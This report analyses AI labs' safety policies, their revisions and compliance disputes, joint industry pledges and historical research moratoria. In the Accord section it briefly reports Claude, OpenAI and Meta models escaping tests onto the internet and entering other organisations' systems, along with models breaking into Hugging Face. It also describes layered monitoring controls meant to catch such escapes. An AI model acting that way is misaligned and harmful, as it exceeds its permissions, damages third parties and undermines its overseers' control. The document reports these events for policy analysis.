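Labs are most likely to race in the third situation. Anthropic does promise to make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar expense, but it won't necessarily delay to do so. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

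If five labs all adopted only the second row, each would have a threshold of 4. They could all be willing to take the same precautions and still wait for one another forever. An assurance contract would suit this case because every lab would already have stated its terms. The first row also helps, since it gives a clear leader a threshold of 0, but it stops applying once another lab catches up.

Both promises to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has revised twice since February. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July, either a model had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or AI progress had to double for reasons probably linked to automated research. Anthropic explained that the threshold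 would not be met if AI sped up research enormously but something else slowed down and kept overall progress constant. This is a sensible way to define runaway progress, but it means that Anthropic's models could become much better at research before either promise applied.

The revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is harder to classify. In February it covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams. Now a model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which seems a higher bar. But the current version also includes weapons about as bad as COVID-19, while the February version applied only to far worse ones.

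### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "High" capabilities, which increase existing risks of severe harm, from "Critical" ones, which create new kinds of risk. A model with High capabilities needs sufficient safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be sufficient. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

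The clause on rivals attracted more attention. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line. The framework itself sets stricter terms. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that lower safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

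Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 40 percent. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would still allow OpenAI to drop to 41 percent. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent this if the rival's model is weaker or has few users, because OpenAI would then be helping misusers whom the rival couldn't. If the rival's model is just as good and anyone can use it, OpenAI could loosen its safeguards a lot. But OpenAI itself judges whether overall risk would increase, and AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally left out how sure the company had to be. It found the new framework clearer than the old one but "not much of a commitment".

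In February 2025, Google DeepMind had written in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This condition could apply to the whole framework and required no particular event, so it was broader than OpenAI's clause, which lets OpenAI lower safeguards in one area after one event.

### Astra reaches the limit

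OpenAI's promise to halt was tested in August 2026, when it evaluated Astra, an upcoming model, and announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Much of its research on Astra and on hacking also had to wait for tougher security. The new monitoring needs about 20 percent extra computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

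This is better evidence than a published framework, because OpenAI gave up training time and computing power. It also acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical. But it might have done much of this anyway, since its models had just broken into Hugging Face and it was under scrutiny. Two weeks is also a short delay for a company that releases several models a year, though the hold on the largest run may have been a bigger sacrifice.

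The episode also exposed a gap in the framework. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026. The company therefore had to decide what safeguards a Critical model needed at a time when finishing the specification would have let it resume work, which is when a company is most tempted to interpret its own rules generously. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a dispute about who was doing this work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained.

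### Disputes over what the promises required

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether AI companies follow their own policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents four of the group's cases.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and rated it High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that under OpenAI's safety framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment (here, the model causing harm on its own initiative). OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also act alone over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear.

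The Midas Project seems to have the better argument. The framework's list of requirements for a High cybersecurity model includes misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use and doesn't mention autonomy, though OpenAI could easily have made autonomy a condition there. OpenAI's reading does have some support, because the framework's description of the risk mentions misalignment in connection with long-range autonomy.

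Google's case concerns an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests by Google had confirmed it was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven.

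In August 2025, Elon Musk's lab, then called xAI, promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. Of the four cases, the release of Grok Code Fast 1 looks most like a plain breach, and it was easy to spot because the promise contained a number.

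The fourth case is Anthropic, which published a separate, less detailed document to comply with California's law shortly before the law took effect. The law therefore didn't hold Anthropic to its voluntary policy, and the company could drop the pause two months later without breaking the law. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. It introduced a Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements and kept its Preparedness Framework for internal practices, including some that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

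### Learning or retreat

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, published its latest AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral objected that the index penalised open-weight developers, whose customers choose their own safety controls. Several reviewers are well-known critics of the industry, and the grades rest largely on public documents. These limitations matter less for the finding on pauses, which anyone can check against the companies' own documents.

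The texts do not settle why the companies changed them. Successive versions of Anthropic's policy contain changes in both directions, including these:

| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full assessments up to six months apart, instead of three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping states develop weapons | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
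| 2.2, May 2025 | | ASL-3 security covers fewer kinds of insider |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports | No general promise to pause |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can ask for outside review | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something | Fewer employees see fully unredacted reports |

Some of these changes look like honest learning. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of updates that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024, and says the extra time improved the tests. It also found that nobody could reliably measure the safety margin the first policy required. A company that kept such rules unchanged would either break them or run worse tests to meet a deadline.

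The removal of the promise to pause is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic gave competition as the reason. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The timing also fits that explanation. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, it removed the promise that crossing such a threshold could have triggered. The chronology was similar for version 2.2, in which Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first applying that standard to a model.

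Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, offers an explanation that combines both readings. He said the old policy created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise could have meant a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if a promise makes honest test results so damaging to the company, a weaker promise might produce more truthful reports. That would be a real lesson about how competition affects the people doing the tests.

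Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. The policy had always allowed revisions, but Anthropic suggested in 2023 that it would loosen the policy substantially only in an emergency. In 2026 it did so to prepare for a situation that it said had not arisen.

Anthropic's future conduct could indicate which of the two readings is right. If competition was the main reason, Anthropic should restore a firm promise to pause once its rivals make one too. If it refused even then, it would be hard to believe that competition was the main reason. If the problem was a badly designed test, Anthropic should replace it with a better one that could still stop a release. The most suspicious pattern would be repeatedly loosening a rule just before one of the company's own models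 would have broken it. A notice period would make that suspicion easier to rule out, but Anthropic's current policy lets it publish a change on the day it takes effect.

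## Signing a joint pledge, and how far signers have complied

A company that signs a joint pledge with its rivals can't rewrite it alone, as it could its own safety policy. If outsiders can also tell who has kept the pledge, each signer has some reason to believe the others will keep it. In practice, the wording is often too vague for anyone to tell who has complied.

### Four pledges

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, known as *red-teaming*, and protecting their *model weights*, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies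 meant to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, drew signers from further abroad, including Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. That could be the most expensive promise to keep in any of the four pledges, though each company sets its own thresholds.

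The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, after several lab leaders had called for a slowdown. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not take part.

On 9 November 2026, companies and governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, no longer including Japan's Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's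 Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

| Pledge | Company signers | What the companies promised | Original deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 | Eight commitments on testing, security, reporting and research | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | February 2025 |
| Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of control and audit | None |
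| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 or 10 | Ways to shut models down, some outside testing and shared warnings | None |

None of the four pledges has a penalty for breaking it. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which leaves disapproval as the only sanction.

### The Accord's four layers

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what each company should have in place:

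1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

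Suppose a lab has an alarm that should go off whenever a model under test reaches the internet. The internal team stages 100 escapes, and the alarm goes off for 80. The auditor stages its own escapes to check that result, and the board committee asks management when it will fix the alarm. The escapes in this example are close to what went wrong in 2026. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents.

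The third layer, the auditor, adds much less if it depends on the second, the internal team. If the two each independently miss one fault in five, only 4 percent of faults escape both. If the auditor just reads the internal team's report, it will miss everything the team missed, so 20 percent escape both. Mascellino's description of the layers doesn't specify how much access the auditor gets.

At first the Accord had no deadlines either. The White House set up a task force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls.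 By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

These dates are the clearest public sign so far that the signers are putting the layers in place. They also suggest that some signers had no auditor by early December, though the task force may have chosen a date that suited the slowest company. Some of the structure is older than the Accord. OpenAI's safety framework already gave a board committee oversight of decisions about dangerous models, so the fourth layer may require little of the company. As Stan points out, nobody set a date for the auditors to finish. A company that hires one on December 31 will have met the deadline, however long the audit takes.

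### Turning the 2023 promises into scores

The best evidence on whether companies keep such pledges concerns the oldest of the four, the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on the commitments' wording. For instance, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. To score a point for this, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

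Two of the researchers scored each of the 16 companies on all 30 questions, 480 decisions in all, and gave a source and a quotation for each. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked and 0 otherwise. The two scorers agreed on 363 decisions, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the other 117. That is a fairly modest level of agreement, since two people scoring at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

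The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent (25 points out of 30), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0 percent and the September signers 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group's two extra months explain the gap, and suggest that its business practices already fitted the commitments better. The scores support that explanation. The six July signers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that shares warnings about flaws, averaged 74.4 percent, while the seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, no better than the weakest September signers. So signing early probably mattered less than being a large developer that already worked on safety with its rivals.

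The averages for each commitment varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

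The last figure, the average security score, is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give Palantir, a data analysis company, full marks in their score table but zero in the text. With a zero, the average falls to 17 percent. Security is the weakest result either way, which is worrying because a company that loses control of its model weights can't recall them.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every kind of risk on the White House's list. They were also the only two that got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

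### What public evidence can't show

Under this method, a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores the same as one that leaves them unguarded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that describing a security system in too much detail can weaken it. They reply that for each security question, at least one company had given public evidence that satisfied it, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. That seems right, but the 23 percent still measures what companies disclosed about their security, which could be better than the score suggests.

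Companies also got credit for things that took no effort. Eight of the 16 made no models that produce audio or images, yet all eight got full points for marking such content. Without those points, the overall average falls from 53 to 50 percent. Every company also got points for joining a forum on AI safety, because all had joined a government consortium, and for reporting what its models can do, which companies would do anyway to attract customers. Without these two questions, the average is 46 percent.

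Companies also did not lose points for contradictory behaviour. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child abuse. But Meta also uses end-to-end encryption, which prevents it from detecting abuse in users' messages.

We can't tell from the scores whether signing changed anything. The researchers looked at what each company had done since the start of 2023, six months before the first signatures, so a practice that began in February could count as compliance with a promise made in July. The scores are better evidence of which companies had good practices and described them than of the pledge's effect.

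### The record on Seoul

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check because the signers promised a specific document by a specific date. Ten of the 16 had published a safety framework by the end of the Paris summit in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the South Korean company Naver had done so earlier. The other six, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI, published theirs that month, just before or during the summit. They might have written frameworks eventually anyway, but it seems unlikely that six companies would have finished in the same fortnight without a deadline.

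xAI's document was only a draft, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date in May and released the final version in August 2025, about six months after the summit. The delay was easy to spot because xAI had said when the document was due.

METR, which tracks these frameworks, counted 12 companies with one in 2025, including two that were not original signers. Six signers were missing from its list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Some had an excuse, because the Seoul text applies to *frontier* models, which match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a company can say it has none. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. But Mistral and Zhipu were still competing to build leading models. Mistral seems to have faced little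 consequence for missing the deadline, since it was among the companies that signed the Paris Call in 2026.

A breach is much harder to establish where the Seoul text gives no date. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its commitments for releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and publishing detailed safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The signers had promised "public transparency" about how they carried out their commitments, but not by the day of a release, so each side could defend its interpretation.

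A published framework is also weak evidence that a company will follow it when doing so hurts its business. The Seoul signers promised to hold back a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Several have since weakened their own promises to pause. Anthropic's current policy doesn't require it to delay if a competitor is careless. That is hard to reconcile with its Seoul pledge, which didn't depend on what competitors did.

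### A promise that outsiders can check

For outsiders to check whether a company has kept a pledge, the pledge needs a date, a specific deliverable and evidence they can see. The promise to publish a framework meets these requirements, but the promise to "empower" a trust and safety team does not. The Accord sets a December deadline and names a deliverable, but if a company announces that it has hired an auditor without naming one, outsiders can't verify the claim.

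A pledge must also specify which models it covers. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry, so a company could avoid any obligation by staying just behind the leader. In September, the White House changed the threshold to the company's own best model.

The Paris Call's wording needs the most tightening. Developers who sign it promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that lets nobody test its models could argue that it is keeping this promise by carrying on as before.

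| Wording in the Paris Call | Problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "where appropriate" | The company decides when | Before each release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| "support the evaluation" | Any help counts | Give 20 working days of access |
| "qualified independent evaluators" | The company decides who qualifies | METR or the UK's AI Security Institute |
| "consistent with existing practices" | The company need not change anything | Delete |
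| "publish the non-sensitive findings" | No date, and the signers decide what is sensitive | Publish the evaluator's summary within 14 days of release |

The promise might read: "From 1 March 2027, at least 30 days before we release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, we will give METR or the UK's AI Security Institute 20 working days of access to it. Within 14 days of the release, we will publish the dates of access, the evaluator's summary and any requests we refused." If the company releases such a model on 1 June, it must give the evaluator access by 2 May and publish the report by 15 June, so anyone can check on 16 June whether the report has been published.

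The company could still get round this by training a model with slightly less computing power, or by calling a new model an update to an old one, which was the issue in the dispute over Google's Deep Think. The evaluators may also be too busy to run the test. And a company could keep its promise, publish an alarming report and go on selling the model, because it promised only to allow a test. A clause that blocked the release until the evaluator was satisfied would fix that, but the companies that refused New York's city council an automatic stop would probably refuse to sign it. Precise wording tends to reduce the number of signers, and Google and Meta stayed out of even the vague Paris Call.

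### Do pledges help or delay the law?

The obvious advantage of a voluntary pledge is that it can take effect faster than a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its AI Office could not fine a model provider until August 2026. The Seoul commitments took effect at once and covered companies in the United States, China, Europe and the Gulf, which no legislature could have done.

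Pledges also let companies try methods before governments require them. Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published the first in 2023, the Seoul signers promised to write their own, and lawmakers in California and New York then required large developers to have one. The laws require less than some companies promised in their frameworks, but they would have been harder to write if no company had written a framework first.

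Critics worry that a pledge can take the place of a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The 2023 signers meant to follow their commitments until regulation arrived, but more than three years later Congress has passed no general law on private AI systems. Congress has had plenty of other reasons not to act, so this doesn't prove that the pledge caused the delay.

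The evidence is more direct for the Accord. According to Basu, it made self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of AI safety failures. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks cited the signing as proof that they were taking responsibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". When officials treat a pledge as the finished policy, it probably makes a law less likely, at least for a while.

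The companies could answer this objection with a conditional commitment, such as a promise to support a law requiring the four layers if any signer misses the January deadline. A company that planned to comply anyway would lose little and gain some protection against a rival that didn't. The Accord the six signed is weaker. Mascellino reports that, under the Accord, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, which doesn't commit any signer to supporting such a law.

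## Halting research by agreement: cases from physics, biology and early AI

None of the four joint pledges requires its signers to stop the same work at the same time. Since 1939, scientists have several times agreed, or tried to agree, to stop certain experiments or keep their results secret. People who want a halt to advanced AI often cite these cases as precedents. The cases differ a lot in what the scientists gave up and in whether someone else could have stopped them without their agreement.

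### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

In *fission*, a neutron splits a uranium atom and releases energy. If each split also releases enough neutrons to split more atoms, the result is a chain reaction, and possibly a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw this as soon as he heard about fission in January 1939. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, but Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

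By mid-March, Fermi and Szilard at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons. The French team published their finding, but nobody had published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Fermi still disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's view, and Columbia asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay its papers.

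On 31 March, Szilard and a colleague cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to hold back its papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. The French were the main group that had not agreed.

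Joliot-Curie's team refused within about a week. He believed in open science, and the team thought a bomb was many years away. They also wanted money to develop nuclear power and might not get it if someone else published first. They doubted everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, especially as Fermi had written to them in February without mentioning secrecy. If they thought each of four other laboratories had a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance of all four doing so was only 66 percent.

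Szilard wanted the Americans to stay silent anyway. They could read the French results while the French couldn't see theirs, so he expected Joliot-Curie to give in eventually. But Columbia released its papers. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was too high but convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

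After war broke out that September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans mostly carried on. Szilard withheld a paper of his own and persuaded others, one at a time, to do the same. Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, stayed secret. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

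In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without realising that it mattered for a bomb. Other scientists protested. Gregory Breit, the new chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee let harmless papers through and circulated the rest privately. Their authors would eventually get credit, with the original date. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on fission, and it did so without any help from the government, though official wartime secrecy later took over.

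Breit's plan was much like Szilard's, so its success owed more to circumstances than to design. By June 1940 Germany was defeating France, and American physicists no longer needed convincing. Breit also wrote from an official position, and he needed the cooperation of a few editors in one country rather than every laboratory in four countries.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Scientists didn't try anything like this again until 1974, as Time's *Doomsday* pointed out. By then biologists could join DNA from different organisms into *recombinant DNA* and copy it inside bacteria, mostly *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut.

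Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks of recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee of 11 responded with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria a new ability to make toxins or resist antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The deferral would last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or could stop such molecules from spreading. The committee also asked for an international meeting early the next year. At least four of its members had done this kind of research, so they were deferring experiments of their own.

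Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This claim is hard to verify because nobody inspected laboratories. However, a biologist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing the result, and publishing it would have revealed the breach.

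About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its risk. In Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the historian Luis Campos describes the meeting as messy and says it began to set guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued rules in June 1976.

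The biotechnology industry hardly existed in 1974, so the moratorium was never tested by the kind of race that came later. Herbert Boyer, one of the 11 scientists who called for the moratorium, co-founded Genentech in 1976, and by 1977 several groups were racing to copy the gene for insulin. One of them, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

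### Bird flu, 2012

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone misuse the research.

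In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in some H5N1 research. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports that the pause covered experiments to make the virus spread more easily between mammals, and work on strains that already spread between ferrets. Fouchier admitted the researchers were worried the government might step in. The US agencies that funded such work said they would observe the pause too.

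The pause did not cover publication. The advisory board reversed its advice in March, though six of its 18 members still opposed publishing some details of Fouchier's study. Both papers came out in full by June, while the pause was still in effect. The pause may have reduced the risk of a laboratory accident, but it did nothing to stop somebody from copying the method.

The researchers extended the pause, then ended it after a year, when they judged that some countries had reviewed their safety rules and others nearly had. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible" in CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. Fouchier planned to restart his non-NIH-funded work within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait for new American funding rules.

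Those rules came in February 2013. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding a wider class of experiments on dangerous viruses until December 2017. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that even the 2024 policy covered only research the government pays for.

### Heritable genome editing, since 2015

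*Heritable genome editing* changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. It became a practical possibility after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In early 2015 two groups of scientists publicly urged researchers not to make babies from edited embryos. That December the organisers of an international summit convened by American, British and Chinese science academies declared that making such babies would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Laboratory research on embryos could continue. Nobody had to sign anything, and the statement didn't specify who would decide when the conditions had been met.

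In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several scientists abroad had known about the project, and some had advised against it, but none of them made it public. A Chinese court found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison.

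Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and China later made such editing a crime. Apart from a third child from the same project, nobody has announced another edited baby. So the norm survived, probably because other scientists had little to gain by copying a man who had gone to prison. That could change if companies see a market. Preventive, an American start-up, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to research heritable editing, though it promised not to go ahead unless the method proved safe.

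### Mirror bacteria, since 2024

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one form of each. A *mirror bacterium*, which nobody can build yet, would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it.

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that as recently as 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to researchers who hoped to create mirror-image cells. In 2022 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, that he was worried about the idea. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, hoping one would find a mistake in Esvelt's argument, but none did. By 2024 the doubters included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant.

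Adamala, Agashe and colleagues recommended in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024) that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, and suggested monitoring purchases of the ingredients, much as some DNA suppliers already screen their orders. They did not propose restricting research on individual mirror molecules, because these may make useful drugs and can't reproduce.

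Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health the next spring that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Several American funders have since refused to support such research, and a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium. But a biosecurity expert told Ireland in early 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared one.

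Scientists disagree more about *ribosomes*, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, because building one would make the remaining steps toward a living mirror cell fairly easy. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, replies that mirror ribosomes could produce medicines and are still very far from a living cell. Others question the danger itself. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, the biochemist David Perrin says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria.

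Supporters of this halt have lost less than a lab would lose from a halt in AI. Some gave up a goal they had worked towards for years, but mirror bacteria are at least a decade away, and mirror molecules offer most of the benefits without the bacteria. The dispute over ribosomes suggests that agreement gets harder once a rule covers something useful.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time, but published only the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report, says OpenAI withheld the larger versions because it was concerned about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI began to call its approach a "staged release". It published a version with 355 million parameters that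 month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

Other groups replicated GPT-2 before the nine months were over. In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, though none had published a copy of the full model. Within days, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University publicly released the weights of a full-size copy. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that withholding a model works only if it is hard to replicate.

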